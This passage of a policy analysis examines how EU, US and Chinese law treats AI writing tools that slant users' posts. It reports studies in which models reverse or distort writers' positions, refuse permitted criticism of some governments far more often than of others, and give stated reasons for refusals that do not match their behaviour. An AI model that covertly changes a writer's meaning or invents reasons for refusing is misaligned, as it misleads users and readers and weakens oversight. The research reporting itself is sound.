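Article 53 separately requires the developer of the underlying model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether these duties include testing for a tendency to push text in one direction. The Act's list of required documents mentions methods for detecting "identifiable biases", which could include political ones. But the developer keeps these documents for regulators, so users wouldn't see them. A network that steers someone else's model through a system prompt also doesn't become the model's provider, so its instructions would not appear in the documents.

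Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce such risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a bias in users' posts would qualify, since the Act's examples mostly concern illegal, false or discriminatory content. Their reading may be too narrow, because the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that developers of models with systemic risk must assess, and its description includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. A better objection to counting this bias as a systemic risk is that the Act defines such risks as specific to the most capable models, while in their experiments small models biased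 posts too.

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended to sway an election, a referendum or the way people vote. Their providers will have to manage risks, test for bias and allow human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Tsirtsis and colleagues say the category doesn't cover the tools they studied, because those tools aren't intended to influence votes. They add that the Act might apply if research established a causal link between such tools and voting. That seems doubtful, because a causal link would show a tool's effect and not its purpose. The category is also easy for a dishonest operator to avoid, since the Act defines intended purpose largely by the provider's instructions and marketing.

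Consumer law offers another route, which Tsirtsis and colleagues don't consider. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 leaves in place the EU's ban on misleading actions or omissions about a product's main characteristics. The ban is the closest European equivalent to the FTC's theory, and, like the FTC, an authority that relied on it would need evidence of what consumers expect.

The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also changed who enforces the AI Act. The AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and systems whose model comes from the same corporate group. National authorities supervise most others. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive role, including certain high-risk uses in Annex III.

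For AI built into a very large platform, the Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry", so legislators expect regulators to examine a tool like the network's button under the DSA first. However, officials who obtain information under either the DSA or the AI Act can use it to enforce the other law only if the company agrees.

### Civic discourse as a systemic risk

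Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large platform to assess its systemic risks every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment has to cover the design of the service and its algorithms, which would include a rewriting button. There are four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism
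- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires reasonable measures to reduce the risks that the platform finds.

Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that biasing people's posts could harm freedom of expression and civic discourse, but they think researchers must first establish that causal link. They are also unsure whether judges would see a systemic risk. In their view, biased text doesn't appear to violate human rights, and it isn't disinformation unless it is false or misleading.

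The wording of Article 34 supports a broader reading. It covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a platform can't wait for proof of harm before assessing a plausible risk. Illegal content is only one of the four groups of risks, and the group on civic discourse isn't limited to false posts. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) also read the article broadly in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, arguing that ChatGPT's risk assessment should cover how it selects, ranks and cites sources, particularly because of possible effects on democratic processes and civic discourse.

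It is harder to say when an effect on civic discourse is negative. Changing one's mind about gun control is a normal part of debate, so a regulator that treated a shift towards gun control as harmful in itself would be taking a side. It could instead object to how the shift happens, because a tool that changes what people say without their noticing distorts the debate whichever side benefits. The network would then have to test how often its rewrites change a post's position on each topic and explain what it had done about the results.

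Under the broad reading, the network would have to investigate the risk but might still conclude that it is low. Platforms have to consider the severity and probability of each risk, and the eight-week chatbot experiment gives some reason to expect small effects.

Recent enforcement lends this reading some support. In November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system, which chooses the videos people see, so it already treats the effects of a design as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements and could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover if the findings are confirmed. The Commission faulted Meta for not assessing specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly,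 and said its risk assessments should consider the best available scientific evidence. By the same logic, a platform with a rewriting button shouldn't ignore published experiments on rewriting tools. But scams are illegal and cost people money, so the case is only a partial precedent for political slant.

### Audits and access to data

Under Article 37, an independent firm checks each year whether the platform has met its DSA duties. This differs from the slant audits described earlier. The auditor could examine whether any slant tests in the network's risk assessment were adequate. If the assessment left the button out, the auditor would first have to decide that it should have been included.

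Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. Vetted researchers can request a platform's internal data to help detect and understand systemic risks, or to judge whether the platform's safeguards are adequate. A wider group, including researchers at nonprofit organisations, can obtain data that is already public on the platform. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is using the first route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

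Researchers could learn little about the button from public data, because people don't publish their drafts. To find out which biased edits people accept, they would need the draft, the suggested rewrite and the final post. Drafts contain things people decided not to say, so this data would be very sensitive, and the network might have to let researchers analyse it on its own systems.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers research that helps to detect systemic risks, which should allow researchers to study slant as a suspected risk. If slant didn't count as a systemic risk until someone proved its effects, researchers might have no right to the data they need to prove them.

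Access also depends on whether platforms cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission found that X had breached Article 40 by failing to give researchers effective access to public data, the legal journal eucrim reports. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

### ChatGPT and Grok

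On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service placed under the DSA's strictest rules. ChatGPT is now one of 28 designated services and has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, was already designated.

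The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can also answer without searching the web. This matters for writing because people who ask ChatGPT to improve a draft usually don't need a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. Other assistants come under these rules only if they, or the services they are built into, qualify as platforms or search engines and have enough users.

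Grok is subject to the DSA through X, and two open proceedings concern it. The Commission opened the first on 26 January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. It lists illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being. It does not list civic discourse, although X has used Grok to give context on users' posts since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

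The second case, from December 2023, concerns X's recommender systems. The Commission extended it on the same day to cover "all systemic risks, as defined in the DSA", including those from X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, as quoted in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). Those risks include risks to civic discourse, so the Commission could examine whether Grok favours one side when it ranks posts. It hasn't announced a similar inquiry into how Grok explains them.

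*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026 and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The reports also give little reason to trust self-assessment. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", yet Grok users went on to generate and share at least 23,000 such images on X. A company that misjudged such an obvious danger is unlikely to look hard for bias in explanations of posts about abortion.

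### Three ways to close the gap

Tsirtsis and colleagues are largely right about the AI Act, which would make the network tell users and detection software that AI was involved but would not make it measure or disclose the slant. Their argument is weaker for the DSA, which probably gives regulators the power to act on slant, though they have not used it. They also doubt that enforcement would work even if the law applied, and they report that platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' data access. The case against Meta shows that the Commission is still prepared to challenge large American companies, but it has investigated Grok for nearly a year without reaching a decision.

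Legislators could add a disclosure duty to the AI Act. Of the three options, only this one would reach smaller platforms and every standalone assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues raise the possibility of labelling all AI-generated content, and call for research into the effects. The labelling experiments described earlier suggest that such labels would do little to reduce persuasion. The DSA offers a better model, since it already requires platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use to rank posts. A similar rule could make operators explain any instructions or training that affect how a writing tool handles political subjects. In the test case, however, the network has steered nothing, so it might have nothing to declare. A new law would also take time, and the Omnibus shows that legislators have recently preferred postponing AI duties to adding them.

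The Commission could instead issue guidance under existing law, as it did in 2024 with DSA guidelines on elections that covered generative AI. It could state in new guidelines that covertly changing users' posts is a foreseeable risk to civic discourse, and that platforms should include built-in AI tools in their risk assessments. It could also amend its Article 50 guidelines to say that a rewrite that changes a post's position is never standard editing. Guidance is relatively quick to issue, but it doesn't bind the courts, which might take the narrower view of systemic risk that Tsirtsis and colleagues expect.

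The third option is to give writing and explanation tools their own heading in every very large platform's risk assessment. The Commission could press for this in the Grok case, where Vergnolle already wants the Commission to make clear that platforms can't leave out integrated services. This would catch the accidental tilt in the test case, which a duty to disclose steering would miss, because the network would have to report what the button does regardless of intent. It would also give auditors a specific item to check and strengthen researchers' requests for data. The Commission should specify a minimum test, such as matched drafts from both sides with results for each topic, to prevent another unconvincing "low risk" rating.

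The second and third options work well together, since guidelines could set out the heading and the test before the next round of annual reports. The results would cover only the largest services, but they would give legislators much better evidence on whether smaller ones need a new law.

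## Governments that set the viewpoint themselves

Disclosure rules and risk assessments leave companies to decide how their assistants treat contested questions. Some governments want to make or influence that decision. They can refuse to buy systems whose answers they dislike, pass laws about what systems may say, or pressure companies informally. The United States has mainly used its buying power, and China has used law.

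### The US government as a buyer

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that models answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
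- Ideological neutrality means that models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order objects to models that incorporate "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Its examples of harm include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Those images were plainly inaccurate, but several of the listed concepts are subjects of research. If an official asks whether employers treat identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, a truthful answer may have to discuss unconscious bias. The truth-seeking principle requires that answer, while the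 list gives a nervous vendor a reason to avoid it. The order names no comparable concepts from the political right.

The order also directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. If a vendor's prompt instructs the model to consider how every policy affects disadvantaged groups, for example, the vendor could show the agency this instruction instead of removing it.

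This might not be enough. The ban on building in judgments has an exception for visible ones, but the ban on manipulating answers does not. One agency might accept the prompt as proof of compliance, while another might treat it as evidence of a violation. The disclosure also goes to the buyer, so the public may learn nothing from it.

### From the order to the contracts

The budget office's director, Vought (2025), issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. He told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. As Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains, the guidance requires vendors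 to supply information but bans no particular model.

Every vendor must provide an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way to report answers that violate the principles. This minimum list does not include the system prompt, although the order names it first as a means of compliance. An agency can therefore buy an assistant without seeing the system prompt, but it may request the prompt and the results of paired-prompt tests if it wants more assurance about a particular use.

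Agencies may also ask about any changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. The answers could reveal the influence of Chinese content rules or European law. The wording seems to cover the rules of US states too, but it doesn't cover changes made to please the federal government.

Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Agencies have since written their own terms, which differ considerably.

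The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) sets out a clause under which a system may not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This goes further than the order's ban on intentional steering, because a model could break the rule through a slant that nobody chose. The clause also leaves out the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. Contractors must test for bias, supply information about system prompts on request and correct any bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

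The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government, first became stricter and then moved in the other direction. Its March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems followed the principles. The June draft required contractors to ensure this without that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft.

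The final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on building in ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any material change that increases bias. The clause covers AI-enabled document tools as well as chatbots, so it applies to some writing tools. GSA plans to follow it with a formal rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

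The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the March draft, which contained the same phrase, gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure and let the government keep its benchmarks secret. A vendor that can't see the benchmarks has a strong reason to guess which answers officials want.

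One day after GSA's softer clause took effect, the Pentagon issued templates for putting the original principles into its own contracts. Its memo requires compliance with the White House directives but lets buyers adapt the contract wording to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company selling the same model to several departments could therefore face different definitions of neutrality.

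### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have publicly cancelled a contract or withheld payment because a model broke the neutrality principle. Grok was the most obvious candidate for such action. In an October 2025 letter, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) said that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order. In February, Public Citizen (2026) complained that GSA was still offering Grok to every federal agency.

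GSA may not have broken any rule by keeping Grok. It agreed to the deal before the guidance existed, and agencies have to amend older contracts only where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Still, the order against biased AI has so far had no visible effect on Grok, the assistant with the best-documented cases of steering.

A government has to set some standard for the tools its own staff use, and the order says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. The legal risk grows if a contract affects what a company offers its other customers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Vendors can avoid much of this problem by giving federal customers a separate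 system prompt. But Trump went beyond federal purchases in his remarks at the signing, urging all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and the rule of law. The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require providers to make answers more accurate, which may be hard to reconcile with protecting the country's image.

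A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A technical document issued in February 2024, since succeeded by a national standard, explains how to test a model before release:

- The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including violations of core socialist values. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
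- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those tested.

Because refusals are limited, a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. It has to give acceptable answers on many political subjects. The method is much like an independent slant audit, except that the state decides which answers pass.

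The results are visible in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with users around the world. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked models whether political leaders and institutions were doing a good job, whether users should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the authorities in all 60 of its clear answers about China, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. V3 favoured the authorities in 47% of its answers about Japan, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast favoured China's authorities 2% of the time.

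The Board accessed these models through Google's cloud service, on servers mainly in the United States, with the optional safety filters switched off. The slant probably comes from the models themselves, then, and not from a filter in DeepSeek's app. But the Board's test can't show that the content rules caused the slant, because a model can also pick up a government's views from its training text.

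ChatGPT shows a similar pattern, although its developer doesn't have to follow China's rules. When asked whether China is a democracy, it replied in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'", according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The example comes from the study of state media described earlier, which found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots.

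### The Oversight Board's study

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to find out whether they refuse more often to criticise leaders of countries that punish such criticism. The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through an independent trust but had no role in the study.

It covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, its questions were about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

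The researchers used seven requests, all in English. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for the yes-or-no opinions described above. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the authorities and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. The researchers sent each request five times and received 13,524 usable responses. They identified refusals with automated classifiers, which agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. An answer that dodged the task, such as a flyer containing only praise, counted as a refusal.

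Models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. The table shows the rates for eight of the models, each based on about 200 responses per group of places.

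| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models stood out for how they praised China's authorities. They refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did, and less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

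Models refused 41% of opinion requests for both permissive and restrictive places, and more than 90% of requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places. Of the responses against protesting, 57% mentioned risk for restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive ones, so that advice doesn't always indicate approval of the government.

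### What could explain the refusals

The Board's title asks whether models are "stifling political speech", and the report concludes that the models extend restrictive laws beyond the countries that passed them. The refusals are clear evidence of unequal treatment but weaker evidence that the laws caused it. The Board acknowledges that it saw only the models' outputs and can't separate the effects of training text, post-training and deliberate restrictions.

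The places differ in more than their laws. The next table shows, for each named leader, how many of five requested flyers three of the models wrote.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, UK | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
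| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Local law alone does not explain the models' refusals, because Gemini and Llama refused no flyers about Erdogan and Claude did not criticise Lai. Claude's caution about Taiwan suggests that international sensitivity also affects its answers. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, which suggests that Google has no company-wide policy of obeying foreign speech laws.

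Concern for the user is another possible explanation. The flyer request said there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that the user was in Thailand, where handing out a flyer against the king can lead to prison. The Board sent its requests from Australia and argues that models might be less willing to help demonstrators in Brisbane, but no request mentioned Brisbane. The limerick requests are better evidence on this point because they don't imply a local protest, and models refused them less often than the flyer requests. Repeating the flyer test with the protest set in Australia would show how much of the gap remains.

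The models' own explanations don't establish why they refused, because, as the Board warns, a model can confidently give a reason that has nothing to do with its refusal. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused one flyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to criticise Erdogan, saying it wouldn't target any world leader, "regardless of country", yet it wrote every flyer about Trump and King Charles.

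The test also didn't reproduce what people see in consumer apps. Its system prompt instructed models to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals. Still, the two models that never refused show the unequal treatment is avoidable.

### Pressure without a rule

Officials can try to change an assistant's answers without buying it or passing a law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the answers might be deceptive under consumer law and demanded internal records about how the companies had shaped the chatbots' responses. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

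The letters relied on a theory similar to the one the FTC proposed a year later, but applied it to an opinion. No fact determines the correct ranking, so a company could be sure of satisfying the attorney general only by producing a ranking he liked or not producing one. It might do either just to avoid the expense of an investigation.

Some official letters are better justified. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies about flattering or delusional answers that could endanger vulnerable users. A rule against all official contact would prevent warnings like these and stop an election office from telling a company that its chatbot was giving the wrong polling date.

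A government can strengthen informal pressure through its spending. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes how GSA removed Anthropic from its purchasing programmes in 2026 in a dispute partly about contract terms allowing "any lawful" use. Because Trump publicly attacked the company as "woke", other vendors might reasonably conclude that they could lose business over their models' politics, even though the dispute was not mainly about political slant.

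Outsiders can learn little about how companies respond. Meta, Google and X publish some information about government demands to remove posts or search results, and OpenAI and Anthropic report government requests for users' data. These reports would not necessarily show that an official had asked a developer to change how a model discusses a president, or that the developer had agreed.

### Who should have the power

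The main argument against government control is that anyone with the power to correct bias must first define it, and can define it to suit themselves. The federal purchasing rules support this concern. The order named only concepts associated with the left, and the contract language changed repeatedly within a year under the same president. A future administration could replace the list with its own and keep the same tests and penalties. Government control can go further when the state also decides which models reach the public, as it does in China.

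The usual reply is that leaving the matter to companies gives the same power to a few unelected firms. The Oversight Board points out that a restriction in one underlying model can affect every product built on it, often without the operators or users knowing. Its results also suggest that governments may influence a model's answers even when they don't set its rules, since American models may be repeating restrictions from Thailand or China.

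The reply is a good reason to place checks on companies, but not to let governments choose the answers. A person who dislikes one company's assistant can try another, although rivals may share its slant. A national content rule applies to every company's assistant. Governments can also investigate a company that resists, a power with no equivalent among companies facing critics.

Setting requirements for the AI tools a government buys for its own staff is the most defensible kind of control, because the requirements can be limited to those tools. It would be safer if agencies dropped the list of disfavoured ideas, relied on paired-prompt tests and published the questions afterwards, so that outsiders could see whether the tests penalised only one side.

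### A duty to publish official requests

The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers at every stage, from training to release and afterwards. It also wants them to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human rights, and to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or official pressure has influenced a refusal. In a precedent from social media, Meta followed the Board's advice and began in 2024 to tell users when it had removed their posts because of a government request.

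A public register could do the same for AI. Each entry would list the official body, the date, the system and subject, the change requested, any legal basis, and what the company did. Officials could still ask a company to correct a wrong polling date, but the public could see whether they had also asked for more favorable answers about the governor.

Government bodies and companies should both have to report government requests. A duty on government bodies is easier to defend in the United States, because the state would be disclosing its own conduct instead of compelling a company to speak. A duty on companies would reveal requests that officials left out, and would cover requests from foreign governments that refused to take part. Some entries would need to be delayed to protect a criminal investigation or a security fix, and a judge or another independent body would decide for how long.

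Publication may not deter officials who want attention. Bailey publicised his own letters, which let him show supporters that he was confronting the companies. A register would also record whether the companies changed anything, information that is usually missing.

The register would capture phone calls and hints less easily than letters, and it would miss any changes a company made to its model before anyone asked. Companies that operate in China might be unable to publish what regulators there had told them. The unequal refusals in the Board's study could have arisen without any official request, leaving the register empty. Regular tests that compare how models treat different governments would still reveal the pattern.

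## Duties designed for writing tools

Most rules for chatbots are written for a person who asks a question and knows a machine is answering. Someone who clicks "improve my post" usually wants better sentences, not an opinion, and publishes the result under their own name. Readers take every claim in the post as the author's, can't tell which ones the tool added, and don't see notices shown to the author.

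### What readers conclude about the writer

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports five linked studies with 2,939 writers and 19,889 readers, all adults in the UK. In the main study, 1,501 people each gave their views on three political proposals, such as compulsory Covid-19 vaccination, from a list of 100 balanced between left and right. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Most changed nothing, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

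Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and were given no indication that AI was involved. The main comparison excluded cases where the writer had preferred their own text. On 100-point scales, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. Writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry. The odds that a reader would put them in a higher education bracket were about five times as high.

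The researchers found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, judged against what the writers had said about themselves. Yet about half of those who preferred the AI version said one reason was that it expressed their views better than they could.

The extra extremity is separate from viewpoint slant because it measures how far a writer seems to be from the middle, in either direction. A tool could make supporters and opponents of a policy seem more extreme by the same amount. Its net slant would be zero, so a duty that covered only slant would miss the problem, even though the tool misrepresented many of these writers.

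The distortion was smaller when people supplied more of the text. Across 20 traits, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from, and between 4.8 and 6.0 points when it reworked a full paragraph. The three models produced almost the same amount of distortion, nearly always in the same direction.

Writers welcomed some of these changes. Their average tolerance for seeming clearer was 81 out of 100, but for seeming more extreme it was only 35. The researchers therefore tried three ways to reduce the unwelcome changes:

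- Pop-up disclaimers told 499 new writers how AI tends to change a text. The writers had to acknowledge them twice, but they edited no more often than 170 others who saw no disclaimer, and they liked the AI text just as much.
- A 113-word instruction told the model not to distort the writer's position. The added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.
- Reranking had the model write several versions. Two other models, trained on readers' ratings from the main study, then picked the version whose position seemed closest to the writer's own. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points.

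With reranking, writers preferred the AI text to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the selected versions also gained less in clarity and confidence. The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to build less distorting tools. That is a reasonable argument for a common rule, since a company that acted alone could lose users to its rivals. But writers still preferred the AI text almost half the time, so the tool remained useful. The researchers tested reranking only on paragraphs drafted from bullet points, where the distortion was large, and it may reduce distortion less in a tool that edits finished posts.

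The last two studies looked at what readers did. In a game with real money, 802 readers could entrust up to 20p to a paragraph's author, and they gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more. Among 7,996 other readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more than human ones on a 100-point scale. Both advantages were larger for paragraphs that AI changed most. But AI changed weak writing more than strong writing, so the advantages may have been larger partly because the originals were poor.

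### Testing whether a rewrite keeps the writer's position

A test duty would require an operator to collect drafts from both sides of each topic, run them through the finished tool and compare their positions before and after. The results should include both which side gains and how often the tool reverses a position. In the rewriting test by Tsirtsis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reversed 4.0% of texts against cloning and 3.8% of those in favour. The two rates are almost equal, but about one rewrite in 25 seemed to argue the opposite of what its author had written. Some of these reversals are probably classifier errors.

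A rule should require more than an instruction telling the model to preserve meaning, which would be the easiest way to comply. The models in the rewriting test had such an instruction, and the longer one in the British study made little difference. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model was instructed to reword advice while keeping its verdict and stance. Only 36.5% of the rewrites kept the adviser's persona, and a third of the "Doomer" replies became "Healer" replies.

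An AI tool asked to fix only the grammar can still change the argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives the example of a student who thought America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The model also had an expert's comments on the draft, which may have led it to change more than the grammar.

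Human readers are the best judges of whether a position has shifted, but the British study used about ten readers per paragraph, which would be expensive to repeat after every update. One of the study's rating models predicted readers' average view of a writer's position to within about 6 points. That error is larger than the typical shift of 4.5 points, so the model can't reliably judge whether the position in a single post has shifted. The errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of posts, unless they tend to go in the same direction.

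Operators could also ask a general language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested this on 80 passages by changing one qualifier in each, such as "some streams" to "all streams". In a second version, a model also reworded everything around the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether the meaning had survived, and any approval of an altered passage counted as a mistake.

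| Judge | Wrong approvals, one change only | Wrong approvals, surrounding text reworded | Wrong approvals, reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Rewriting tools usually reword the whole text, so a simple check is likely to have the high error rates in the third column. The checklist, which had the judge examine each claim, qualification and degree of certainty, worked well for three of the four models. But the experiment included no faithful full rewrites, so it is unknown how many of those a judge using the checklist would reject. A judge that rejected every rewrite would also score 0%. GLM's results hint at this problem, because with the checklist it rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

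The test should also cover translation, because a translated post can lose a word like "perhaps". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the EU's final guidelines treat AI translation as standard editing, which needs no machine-readable mark.

### Showing the writer what changed

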